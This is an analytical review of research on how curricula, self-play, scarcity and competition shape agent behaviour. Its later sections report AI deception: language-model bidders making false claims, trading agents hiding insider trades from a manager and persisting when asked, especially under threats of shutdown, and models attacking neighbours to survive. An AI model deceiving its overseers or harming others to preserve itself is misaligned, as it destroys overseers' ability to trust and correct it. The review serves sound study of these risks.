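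Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) combined regret with POET's idea of altering existing tasks in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. Their method, ACCEL, starts with simple levels, makes small random changes to those with high regret, and keeps the changed levels if their regret is also high. They also suggest adding extinction events, which would remove levels rather than agents.

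ACCEL's agents solved 53% of randomly generated mazes far larger than any they had trained on. The next best method, which picks high-regret levels from randomly generated ones, solved 25%. On a walking task like POET's, ACCEL scored almost three times as high as its best competitor. Many of the random courses were too hard to learn from, and Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that agents trained on them may have learned only to avoid falling. Starting with simple levels mattered more for walking than for mazes.

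These results come from 2020 and 2022, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The comparisons are still useful because they show that a curriculum matched to an agent's skill can beat both random difficulty and unlimited hostility.

ACCEL's results are weaker evidence about planning. The successful agents in its large mazes roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping the wall on their left until they reached the exit. An agent that follows this rule can solve any maze whose walls are all connected without considering routes in advance. The carefully graded curriculum produced a general solution that doesn't require planning.

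### A larger and more varied pool of tasks

The left-hand rule would be little use to an agent that had to work out new rules in each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with rules for how objects turn into other objects when they touch. Some of these rules are hidden. The agent gets several tries at each task and keeps its memory between them, so it can experiment in early tries and use what it learned in later ones. Its weights don't change during a test.

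On 30 new hand-designed tasks, the agent improved over successive tries about as fast as human players. It typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. But unlike the human players, it could not solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another. This kind of tool use was extremely rare in training.

The team varied the number of training tasks, where each task combines a physical layout with a set of goals and rules:

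| Pool | Layouts | Goals and rules | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents of the same size did better on new tasks after training on the large pool of tasks than on the small one, particularly on the tasks where agents scored worst. The larger of two networks benefited more, probably because it had overfitted to the small pool. Task complexity had a separate effect, as making the network larger helped less when the tasks were simple.

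The team also compared random task selection with two automatic curricula. One filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent, and the other repeated tasks with high estimated regret. Both led to much better adaptation than random selection and needed less computation to reach a given level. However, the team trained only one agent for each condition in these comparisons, relying on earlier evidence that repeated runs gave similar results.

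The experiment shows that variety and suitable difficulty help agents adapt, but not that they cause a world model to emerge. The designers had already built in a component that learned to predict rewards, actions and future success up to four steps ahead. The agent's behaviour also doesn't show whether it planned, because it could have tried combinations and remembered what worked without predicting the results.

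### Opponents who improve together

The case against harsh conditions applies mainly to tasks that no agent can solve. A harsh contest can still have winners. For example, if 64 agents play in pairs and a copy of each winner replaces the loser, half the population dies in every round, however good the agents become, but there are always 32 winners to copy. If all 64 had to beat an unbeatable opponent instead, they would all lose, and selection could not favor the better agents.

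Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, has the same advantage. If the game is fair and rarely ends in a draw, each side wins about half the time, the success rate at which groups are most likely to be informative. Leibo and colleagues add that past versions of the agent make opponents "neither too strong nor too weak". They also discuss a method in which successful groups grow and so face more rivals.

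But balanced opponents do not guarantee progress. Players can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, relearning ones they had abandoned. Leibo and colleagues note that successful methods usually also include a wide range of older opponents. Players can also run out of things to learn in a simple game. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so there is again no difference in score to learn from.

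*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested self-play in language models using noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Self-play raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%, although none of the games involved the test questions. The same model reached only 39.7% when it was trained instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

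As a more direct control for competition, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on games against opponents that never improved. They report that this failed, while self-play kept improving the model. Both methods used reinforcement learning, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A model can learn to exploit a fixed opponent's habits, but an opponent that learns will correct them.

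Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, make it possible to compare the benefit of games with that of other practice. They had language models write 26 new competitive games, which they added to the three from *SPIRAL*. A small model first imitated a larger one and then trained by self-play. The first three training conditions in this table used the same amount of text from the same larger model:

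| Training | Average on 13 reasoning tests |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Imitation on non-game problems | 60.8% |
| Imitation on the three original games | 60.6% |
| Imitation on the expanded set of games | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Most of the improvement came before the small model played any games. Self-play added 2.4 points, and training on problems without an opponent added nearly as much. Even the 2.4 points may overstate the effect of competition, because the main experiments did not include a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning without an opponent. The gain also depended on how the algorithm estimated the expected result of each game. With the method from *SPIRAL*, self-play on the same games added only 0.2 points.

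The results also varied between models, and for one of the four that Li and colleagues tested, imitation on non-game problems beat imitation on games by 5.8 points. The variety of games had a clearer effect. With the number of recorded games held constant, the small model in the table averaged 59.1% after imitating games from four families and 63.5% after imitating games from 23 families.

Better scores on reasoning tests are not direct evidence of planning. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that models can learn to win through rules that apply to only one game, such as "King beats Queen". Liu and colleagues found written reasoning in which the model worked through cases one by one or calculated the expected value of a choice. If this reasoning guides the model's moves, it is close to forming options and evaluating their consequences. But as with other reinforcement learning on language models, self-play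 may only have made an existing habit more common.

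## Scarcity and competition for resources

Agents can make a task harder for one another by improving, as in self-play, or by becoming more numerous. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that rising incomes lead to population growth. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat et al., 2018) turns this idea into a training algorithm. When agents do well in one place, the algorithm sends more agents there. Crowding then lowers the reward for their old behaviour, so they have to find new behaviour to keep their rewards up.

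### Crowding as a reason to explore

The algorithm runs many copies of the same environment, called islands. Each agent belongs to a species, and all members of a species share one neural network. Training repeats three steps:

1. Each species has a probability for every island. The algorithm uses these probabilities to draw an island for each member.
2. The agents play one episode, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates the species' network with the experience of all its members.
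3. The algorithm raises the probability of islands where members earned more than the species' average, and lowers the probability of the others.

Each island's probability μᵢ depends on an adjustable number wᵢ. If φᵢ is the average reward on island i, the update works out to

Δwᵢ = α μᵢ (fᵢ − f̄), with fᵢ = φᵢ − η log μᵢ,

where f̄ is the average of f across the species and α sets the size of the step. The term with η gives a bonus to islands that have few members, so some agents always remain on poor islands.

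The total number of agents is fixed at 960 across 60 islands, an average of 16 per island, so one island can grow to 32 only if others shrink. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a model of migration. No lineage dies out, and the pressure comes from crowding.

The first test was a game about young clams on a 36-by-60 grid. A clam can swim until it chooses to settle, after which it grows a shell, filters food from the water and never moves again. It can't feed until it settles, so an agent that follows its rewards learns to settle immediately. Much richer feeding spots lie more than ten steps away, out of the clam's sight at the start. Once training has raised the chance of settling to 50% per step, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 lasts ten steps, so a lone agent has almost no chance of finding the richer spots.

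When there are many clams, settling immediately no longer works, because they start close together and clams whose shells touch filter no food. A clam does better if it swims a little further than the others. If there are enough clams, this spreading eventually brings some of them to the rich spots.

Leibo and colleagues tested each trained agent alone. Agents from the crowded islands swam straight to a rich spot, but two kinds of agents that had only trained alone did not. One kind used standard reinforcement learning. The other also received a curiosity bonus for situations it had failed to predict, and it occasionally found the rich spots but did not learn to return to them.

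Agents trained in groups of a constant 32 also found the rich spots. They seemed to do so less reliably, and they eventually went back to settling immediately, but Leibo and colleagues judged this from training curves and reported no statistical test. Most of the benefit probably came from crowding, with the changing population sizes adding some reliability. *Neural MMO* (2019) also reports that large populations encouraged exploration and skilful behaviour in a larger simulated world.

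Crowding can lead clams to learn, in small stages, a route to food they can't see. Each stage yields more reward than the last, so they don't need foresight to find the food. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation", since the agents never have to give up immediate reward to learn something useful later. Although the clams appear to be thinking ahead, the trained policy may be only a habit of swimming in one direction until a rich spot comes into view.

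A second game rewarded division of labour. Two kinds of shrub suppressed each other's growth, and agents earned more the longer they ate only one kind. Four species of 240 agents did better than one species of 960, both per agent and in total. A single species has to fit both diets, and a way to choose between them, into one network, whereas separate species can each learn one diet.

### Depletion, exclusion and restraint

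Many foragers, unlike the clams, can use up their food. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues trained agents to collect apples that grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing its apple if more than four apples are nearby, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and no chance with none, so a stripped area stays bare until the episode ends. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. A hit brings no direct reward to the shooter and no direct penalty to the target.

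An agent that trained alone learned to harvest sustainably, but a group went through three phases. For about 900 episodes apples stayed plentiful, and the agents stopped using the beam because it gained them nothing. Then they became so good at harvesting that, at the worst point, they stripped the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, because the agents had discovered that they benefited from removing a rival when apples were scarce. They gradually began to remove rivals when apples were more abundant too.

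The fighting protected the apples by reducing the number of agents harvesting them. If every agent is hit ten times in a 1,000-step episode, each misses 250 steps, which reduces harvesting about as much as removing a quarter of the agents. By the end of training, the group collected slightly more than it had at the start. When Perolat and colleagues removed the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

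The recovery did not require any agent to foresee the shortage. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource, without advanced cognition. The best candidate for foresight is an agent in another experiment, the only one of twelve with the beam. It guarded a small territory, kept the apples there growing and collected more than the other agents, which exhausted most of the map. Leaving an apple so that more can regrow means accepting less now for more later. But the agents learned from experience to estimate the long-term reward of each action, so they could learn to leave apples alone without predicting what would happen next.

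Scarcity clearly affected what the agents learned, since the same group stopped using the beam when resources were plentiful and took it up when they became scarce. Perolat and colleagues did not test whether slower regrowth would have made the agents take up the beam sooner. Their results also show why reward is a poor measure of ability when resources are scarce. The agents received less reward during the collapse than at the beginning because they had become much better at harvesting.

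Evolution can also produce restraint. In the simulation by Hamon and colleagues, thousands of agents with recurrent networks foraged on a 200-by-400 grid, where food spread from existing food. Agents that travelled quickly did well early on, when food was abundant. After about 200,000 steps, food became scarcer and slow-moving agents that stayed beside a patch of food became more common, after which the two types coexisted.

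Hamon and colleagues tested 50 agents from the end of this run, each alone, with low, medium and high amounts of food. They measured greediness by dividing the test into 20-step periods and calculating how often an agent ate in periods when it could see food. Nine of the 50 were significantly less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. Their weights did not change during the test, so each had a single policy that responded to the density of food.

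In the environment where these agents evolved, waiting beside a dense patch of food helped them because the patch would spread. Food did not grow back in the test, but the nine agents still held back from eating. This could be explained by a fixed rule, such as "if there is food all around, wait", or by a forecast of regrowth, since the agents could not know at first that regrowth was off. When Hamon and colleagues allowed reproduction, so that competitors appeared during the test, agents ate more on average at first and then slowed down again.

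The main analysis covers only one of the two runs that avoided collapse. Hamon and colleagues think the agents learned to forage sustainably because their food had nearly run out, but they did not compare them with a population whose food never ran low.

### Scarcity in the prompt

In these experiments, training or evolution changed the agents' networks. Researchers have also put already trained language models into simulated worlds with scarce resources. At each turn, a program describes the agent's situation in text, and the model chooses an action. This is elicitation, because a famine changes the text but not the model's weights. The selection term in the Price equation is zero because the famine doesn't change the probability of any response to a given prompt.

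Moving the agents to an easier world is one way to tell whether scarcity elicited a behavior or selected for it. The clams trained in a crowd still swam to the rich spots when they were alone. By contrast, a language-model agent that has been through a famine will act as if the famine never happened once its stored memories are gone.

While they last, those memories can affect what agents do. Agents in *The Energy Society* choose among easy, medium and hard jobs. In the competitive version, hard jobs made up 38% of attempts when agents could see the results of earlier rounds and 57% when they could not. Selection can also act on the text that agents receive. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of language-model agents, offspring inherit a parent's personality traits with random changes, and these traits become part of their prompts. A famine could therefore make some personalities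 more common without changing the underlying model. The famine would select for behaviour in the model itself only if a developer trained the model on something the famine had influenced, such as transcripts of the surviving agents.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models on a grid where agents lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. The prompt did not tell them to survive, but did tell them they could share energy or kill other agents to take theirs. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83% of trials.

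Killing the neighbour could delay starvation by at most 20 steps, because the neighbour had no more than 20 units to take. The two-agent test also had no version with plenty of food, so it doesn't show how much of the aggression was due to scarcity.

When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. Such sensitivity to wording is expected of elicited behaviour. But the published averages are consistent with six trials per condition, in which case the rate fell from five in six to one in six. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p = 0.08 for that difference, so it could be due to chance.

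In another experiment, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied, while GPT-4o-mini complied half of the time. When the path crossed poison and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o and three smaller models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied, but they moved only about 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so some of their agents may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that stayed out of the poison may have been protecting itself, or it may have judged that the task would fail. Either way, it could have used the warning to anticipate a consequence, which is closer to foresight than attacking a neighbour is.

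Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour to pretraining on human writing, which contains a lot of reasoning about how to stay alive. If they are right, the models acquired the behaviour before they faced scarcity in the simulation.

### Scarce and plentiful worlds

*TerraLingua* compares scarce worlds with a plentiful one. Each run began with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid and lasted up to 3,000 steps, or until everyone had died. An agent lived for at most 100 steps, so a population could last only by reproducing. Agents could talk, give or steal energy, and leave written notes for others to read and edit. There were five runs of each kind:

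| Food | Agents' view of the past | Average length of run | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | 1 step | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Scarce | 20 steps | 755 steps | 2.8 |
| Plentiful | 20 steps | 419 steps | 3.7 |

When agents saw the same amount of the past, populations in the scarce world lasted 1.8 times as long as those in the plentiful world and wrote fewer notes per agent. The difference between the first and last rows is larger, at four times as long, but there the agents in the plentiful world also saw more of the past, which seems to have harmed them. Even the smaller difference may not be due to scarcity alone, because the scarce food was concentrated in a few places and the plentiful food was spread evenly. Agents that gather around the same patch have more opportunities to cooperate, however much food it holds.

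Agents often built on earlier notes. The longest chain of notes averaged 175 links in the scarce world and 102 in the plentiful one. *TerraLingua* treats the longer chains as a sign of cumulative culture, but the populations in the scarce world also had four times as long to build them. Divided by average run length, the longest chain comes to about 10 links per 100 steps in the scarce world and 24 in the plentiful one.

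A second language model labelled the agents' behaviour from the logs. It recorded 0.093 acts of aggression per agent in the plentiful world, more than in most of the scarce ones. The highest rate, 0.12, came from a scarce world where agents could not read notes. Cooperation was far more common than aggression in every world, although one agent posted a false warning about food. The plentiful world's higher aggression might mean that scarcity encourages cooperation, but the agents' longer view of the past could also have contributed.

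The results of *The Energy Society* are mixed too. Five models with between 4 and 9 billion weights earned energy by answering multiple-choice questions. They used energy for every word they generated, and larger models used more per word. Agents had instructions to maximise their own energy in one version and the group's in the other. Each version had ten runs of 30 rounds, five with 12 jobs per round and five with only 6.

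With fewer jobs, one of the two larger models in the competitive version stayed active for 9 rounds on average instead of 14, but the other stayed active for 7 instead of 5. In the cooperative version, two of the small models did better with fewer jobs, earning about 1.3 units of energy for each unit they spent, up from about 0.9. They spent less energy deciding what to do, perhaps because they had fewer jobs to consider, and they succeeded at more of the hard jobs they attempted.

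Agents sometimes chose the same job and had to split the reward if they succeeded. With 6 jobs instead of 12, this happened 17.2 times per competitive run, up from 12.8, and 10.0 times per cooperative run, up from 8.6. If three agents choose at random, the chance that at least two pick the same job is 24% with 12 jobs and 44% with 6, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that coordination got worse.

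Changing the goal stated in the instructions had a clearer effect than scarcity did. No agent donated energy in the competitive version, with either 12 jobs or 6. In the cooperative version, donations made up 29% of one small model's actions with 12 jobs and 24% with 6.

### Is there a best level of scarcity?

A comparison of two levels of scarcity can't show whether a moderate level is better than both plenty and famine. Pasichnyk (2026) tried more levels in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, named after a rule in psychology that performance is best under moderate stress. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a 9-by-9 grid, where they could gather food, move, attack, trade, rest or train. Pasichnyk varied the upkeep, the amount of food an agent needs per turn.

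The main experiment had eight food sources that each produced 3 units per turn, or 24 in total. That is enough for 12 agents at an upkeep of 2, so even the mildest setting could not feed all 16. The second and last columns of this table follow from the published figures:

| Upkeep | Agents the food could support | Turns played | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 60 | 11 | 1.7 |
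| 4 | 6 | 60 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 60 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 58 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 20 | 8 | 4.0 |

Trade peaked at an upkeep of 5, with 29 trades, and Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation is greatest when agents are in real danger but have time to work together. But each upkeep level had only one run, apart from a second run at an upkeep of 2 that produced 12 trades, and all six runs used the same random seed. Two earlier runs, also at an upkeep of 2 and with the same number of food sources, produced 37 trades and 4 trades, a range that includes the peak of 29. They used an older version of the simulation, so they are not exact repeats, but they show how much the number of trades can vary without any change in scarcity.

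The number of trades is also likely to peak at a middle level of scarcity even if scarcity steadily increases the agents' interest in trading, because deaths reduce the total number of actions. The share of actions that were attempts to trade was 2.8% at an upkeep of 2, 8.4% at 5 and 9.5% at 7, the highest of any level. But as agents died, the total number of actions fell from 648 to 419 and then to 201, which works out to about 18, 35 and 19 attempts.

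Pasichnyk's evidence for collapse under extreme scarcity comes from an earlier set of 13 runs. In the five games with upkeeps of 7 to 15, play lasted 5 to 12 turns, and agents spent most of their actions moving in search of food. Pasichnyk reports that social behaviour disappeared, although the full results list at least one attack in each of these games and one or two trades in three of them. These worlds also had only one or two food sources, so upkeep was not the only difference.

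The agents in these games may have died too soon to do much else. Pasichnyk estimates that an agent's starting supplies last about 12 turns at an upkeep of 5, which means about four turns at 15. A game that short reveals little about how complex an agent's behaviour could be.

Pasichnyk also tried a gentler kind of competition, in which survival was easy but agents had to persuade others to reproduce with them. The single run had no attacks and eight messages between agents, compared with 76 attacks in an earlier run with an upkeep of 2, where agents couldn't send messages. The gentler world also used a smaller grid and a shorter game, so it is unclear which change prevented the attacks.

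The claim that moderate scarcity is best for cooperation depends mostly on a single run with 29 trades. *TerraLingua* and *The Energy Society* have more runs, but each compares only two levels of scarcity, and neither shows a clear improvement in coordination. Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test covers only the most extreme level. Their results also suggest that the relationship between scarcity and cooperation might vary by model, since some models attacked and others shared under the same conditions.

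Repeating Pasichnyk's experiment with many seeds, and comparing only the first 20 turns at each level, would show whether the peak is real. But the result would only show how an existing model responds to hunger. To find out whether moderate scarcity produces agents that are better at trading or planning, researchers would have to train separate groups at different levels of scarcity and test them all in the same world.

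## Deception under competition

Scarcity gives agents a reason to mislead one another as well as to trade or fight, but very different processes can produce misleading behaviour. Suppose several agents forage on a beach at night, each with a lamp that the others can see.

- **Evolved misleading signal.** An agent flashes its lamp when it is far from food, and others walk towards the light and find nothing. It does this only because ancestors that flashed there had less company when they ate. Nothing inside it represents what the others believe.
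- **Concealment.** An agent turns its lamp off while it eats, so nobody learns where the food is.
- **Planned lie.** An agent predicts that a light behind the dune would make its rival believe there is food there, and that the rival would then leave. It flashes its lamp behind the dune for that reason.

All three count as deception, and concealment can be either a reflex or a plan. An experimenter could tell which is behind a misleading signal by changing what the rival knows. If the rival has just searched behind the dune, a light there won't fool it. An agent that plans its lies should then stop flashing, while one with an evolved signal would carry on. *After 150 years of watching* similarly argues that, because deceptive behaviour can appear at low levels of complexity, species should be compared by how complex their deception is or how well it carries over to new contexts.

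### Robots that lure rivals away from food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for the same time at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light without penalty. The robots foraged in colonies of ten, but only eight could feed at once, so a robot that guided others to the food risked losing its own place.

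Colonies consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. In half of the treatments, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots became parents. In the other half, the parents were all 200 robots from the best 20 colonies. Each combination ran 20 times for 500 generations, and Floreano and colleagues compared the results with colonies whose blue lights were disabled:

| Colony | Parents | Where robots used the blue light | Colony score compared with no lights |
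|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Higher |
| Clones | Best individuals | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Far from food | Lower |

Misleading signals evolved only in the last treatment, where they appeared in all 20 runs. The robots still tended to approach blue light in 17 of those runs. Floreano and colleagues think this attraction is left over from early generations, when robots flashed at random. Because robots gathered at the food, most of the blue light came from there, and following it was a good strategy. Flashing elsewhere could then draw rivals away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if the robots were slowly adapting to the false signals.

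A made-up example shows why honest signals survived in the other treatments. Suppose a robot that lights up at the food loses 4 points through crowding, while the other nine robots gain 10 points in total. Among unrelated robots that compete as individuals, the signaller loses 4 points and gains nothing. In a colony of clones, all ten signal, so each loses 4 points and gains 10. When whole colonies compete, even one signaller among unrelated robots adds 6 points to its colony's total, which makes the colony more likely to reproduce.

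A fifth of the population reproduced in every treatment, so harsher selection can't explain why misleading signals evolved in some treatments and not others. Conflict of interest can explain it, since removing the conflict through either relatedness or colony selection was enough to prevent those signals. The treatments weren't perfectly matched, because selection worked more efficiently in some than in others, and scores differed even without lights. A bacterial experiment in *Conflict of interest and signal interference* found a similar pattern. The less related the bacteria were, the less active a gene for producing their chemical signal became.

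Scarcity could still matter by creating the conflict. If all ten robots had fitted around the food, they would have had much less reason to mislead one another. Floreano and colleagues didn't vary the space around the food, so their results show what determines whether the robots are honest or deceptive at one level of crowding, but not whether more crowding would produce deception sooner.

The robots had almost no capacity for planning. Each robot's network connected ten inputs directly to three outputs through 30 weights. Its only memory was a trace of its last contact with food or poison, which faded to under 1% of its strength within five seconds.

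### Hiding information, and why it stops short

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), unrelated robots again competed as individuals in a similar arena. Every robot's blue light came on at random half of the time in one version of the experiment, while in the other the robots could evolve how they used the light.

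Mitri and colleagues measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). When the robots' use of the light could evolve, this measure peaked at 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply until about generation 46. From generation 23 onwards, it was significantly lower than in the version with random lights. By the end, robots at the food had their lights on only about 13% of the time, compared with 50% at the start. Most (61.5%) never lit up there, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

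Concealment never became complete because it weakened the selection that had produced it. Once robots paid less attention to blue light, a robot that lit up at the food attracted fewer rivals and so lost less. Some information also remained because the robots were crowded together. Eight robots that each light up 13% of the time still produce about one light at any moment.

False signals face a similar limit. In the model in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, plants can warn their neighbours of an attack. A false warning can benefit the sender because its neighbours waste resources on defence. But the neighbours then evolve to ignore warnings, so false warnings don't last.

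How many false alarms receivers will tolerate depends on what a mistake costs them. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, describes this trade-off. If a share p of alarms is genuine, fleeing is worthwhile when

p × (cost of ignoring a real alarm) > (1 − p) × (cost of fleeing from a false one).

If ignoring a real alarm is 10 times as harmful as fleeing from a false one, a monkey should flee as long as more than 9% of alarms are genuine. If it is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1%. Monkeys should therefore tolerate more false alarms when the predator is deadlier. Harsher selection could increase deception without the deceivers getting better at planning.

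### Training an agent to hide its role

Robots that evolve by mutation may differ from agents that learn by gradient. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in a game with three teams. Four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier harvests trees. Only red can see which team the others belong to, so red could benefit from passing as a member of another team.

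Red played for the game's normal rewards in four training runs. In another four, it also received a bonus for actions that would mislead others about its role. The bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = (chance that a red player would take this action) / (average chance across all roles),

and the average is weighted by how likely the observer thinks each role is. Suppose that a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that a player is red. If red players would fire east in that situation 60% of the time and others 10% of the time, the average is 20% and ρ is 3. The shot would triple blue's suspicion to 60%, and the bonus would be about −1.1. If the player instead walks towards a tree, which red players do 10% of the time and others 35%, ρ is 1/3. Suspicion falls to about 7% and the bonus is +1.1.

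With the bonus, blue soldiers gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 without it. A soldier who knew only the size of each team would give 0.659. Red's average score rose only from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale from −10 to 10.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, so its direct conflict of interest with blue was not enough to produce deception here. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less useful than they had expected or hard to learn. Scores were slightly better with the bonus, which suggests that deception had at least some value and fits the second explanation.

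Green, which never received the bonus and had no stake in the general's fate, became increasingly deceptive during training. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had learned to imitate green, so green had to hide its role to avoid blue's attacks. If so, the threat of attack made deception useful to an agent that wasn't competing for the same goal. They didn't test this explanation, for instance by preventing blue from shooting green.

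### Bidders that rewrite their instructions

*Evolving Deception* uses 50 scenarios in which two language models bid for a client's contract. Each model has a private profile of its real costs and abilities. In one scenario, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bidder would have to admit that it can't meet the terms. The client sees only what the bidders write, and a separate model compares their statements with the profiles.

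To evolve, a bidder goes through a five-round session, reflects on the result and rewrites its own instructions once. Its weights don't change. Nor does the procedure copy successful bidders and discard others, so it involves no selection between agents. These are the averages for the six models when their instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
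| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with at least one false claim | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

In the baseline sessions, each bidder makes a single statement, so the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one. But the averages are 88% of sessions and 48% of turns, which casts some doubt on the size of the increase.

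Three of the models also evolved under different advice, this time with permission to deceive. When the advice was to stay honest, about 40% of turns contained a false claim, compared with 82% for two of the models without any advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid under the honest advice, which suggests that deception doesn't always win. However, Gemini and Kimi K2 still made more than five false claims per session, about as many as Kimi made when advised to deceive. *Evolving Deception* attributes this to more intense rhetoric, although it defines the measure as a count of false claims.

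The better evidence that deception helps comes from testing evolved strategies in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen3-Max won all of their bids there after being advised to deceive, while Qwen won only 67% after being advised to be honest. The client never finds out whether a winner kept its promises, which favours liars. *Reimagining pheromone signalling in the model nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* summarises theory and evidence that animals send honest signals mainly to relatives and to individuals they meet repeatedly. The client here is not related to the bidders and does not meet them repeatedly.

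Every version of the experiment had two bidders competing for a single contract. None removed the rival or raised the penalty for losing, so the experiment can't show how much of the dishonesty came from competition or whether harsher competition would increase it.

### Teams under pressure

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied pressure directly. In their simulation, a trading agent receives a confidential tip that two companies are about to merge, while public analysis recommends not trading the shares. The agent decides whether to trade and reports its reasons to a manager, who then asks whether it knew about the merger. They measured persistent deception as the share of all runs in which the agent trades on the tip, hides this in its report and keeps up the deception when asked.

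A single agent did the whole task in one version. In the other, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy and a third decided and reported. Onyame and colleagues tested seven models with four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. There were 100 runs for each combination, or 14,000 with single agents and 14,000 with teams. The published rates for each kind of pressure work out as follows:

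| Pressure | Persistent deception, single agent | Persistent deception, team |
|---|---|---|
| Failure means layoffs, shutdown and possible deletion | 36% | 87% |
| Detection is unlikely | 38% | 59% |
| The agent has already refused on ethical grounds | 31% | 57% |
| The agent has already refused for fear of being caught | 31% | 52% |
| Detection is likely | 19% | 56% |

On average across the models, teams deceived more than single agents in all 20 combinations of instructions and pressure. The gap was widest, at 71 percentage points, when agents had ethical instructions but faced shutdown. For single agents, the threat of shutdown had about the same effect as a low risk of detection. It stood out from the other pressures only in teams, so the effect of harsh conditions depended on whether agents worked alone or together.

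Multiplying the rates of the three steps shows where the overall difference comes from:

- **Single agents:** 35.4% traded × 90.8% of those hid the reason × 96.5% of those kept it up = 31.0%.
- **Teams:** 68.2% × 91.4% × 99.8% = 62.2%.

If teams had traded as rarely as single agents, their deception rate would have been only 32.3%. The main reason teams deceived more is therefore that they more often did something worth hiding. They may have traded more often because the agent making the decision received a colleague's recommendation. Giving a single agent the same recommendation as fixed text would test this.

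Shared interests encourage honesty only between the agents that share them. The team members had a common goal and were not competing with one another, but they misled an outsider. Similarly, cloned robots in a colony might signal honestly to one another and still deceive a rival colony.

All of this concerns models with unchanged weights. When Onyame and colleagues changed the weights by training on examples of honesty unrelated to trading, persistent deception in teams fell from 62% to 30%. Further training with a smaller, honesty-trained model as the teacher reduced it to 15%. The pressures in the prompt stayed the same, so training can strongly change how a model responds to them.

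### When a broken declaration is a lie

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) looks for lies in a game about shared resources. Twenty agents, all run by GPT-5 mini, build industry and military force for up to 40 turns and can attack their neighbours. Industry uses up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The prompt falsely states that green energy restores the biosphere. In some versions, agents also declare whom, if anyone, they will attack next.

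Bhandary and colleagues count a declaration as false if the agent then does something else. By this measure, agents lied even without permission. Permission to lie mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing. Runs with permission also had more attacks, about 345 per run compared with 312 to 321, but a larger share of agents survived. Survival rose from 26% to 40% in runs without a record of who had kept their word, and from 32% to 47% in runs with one.

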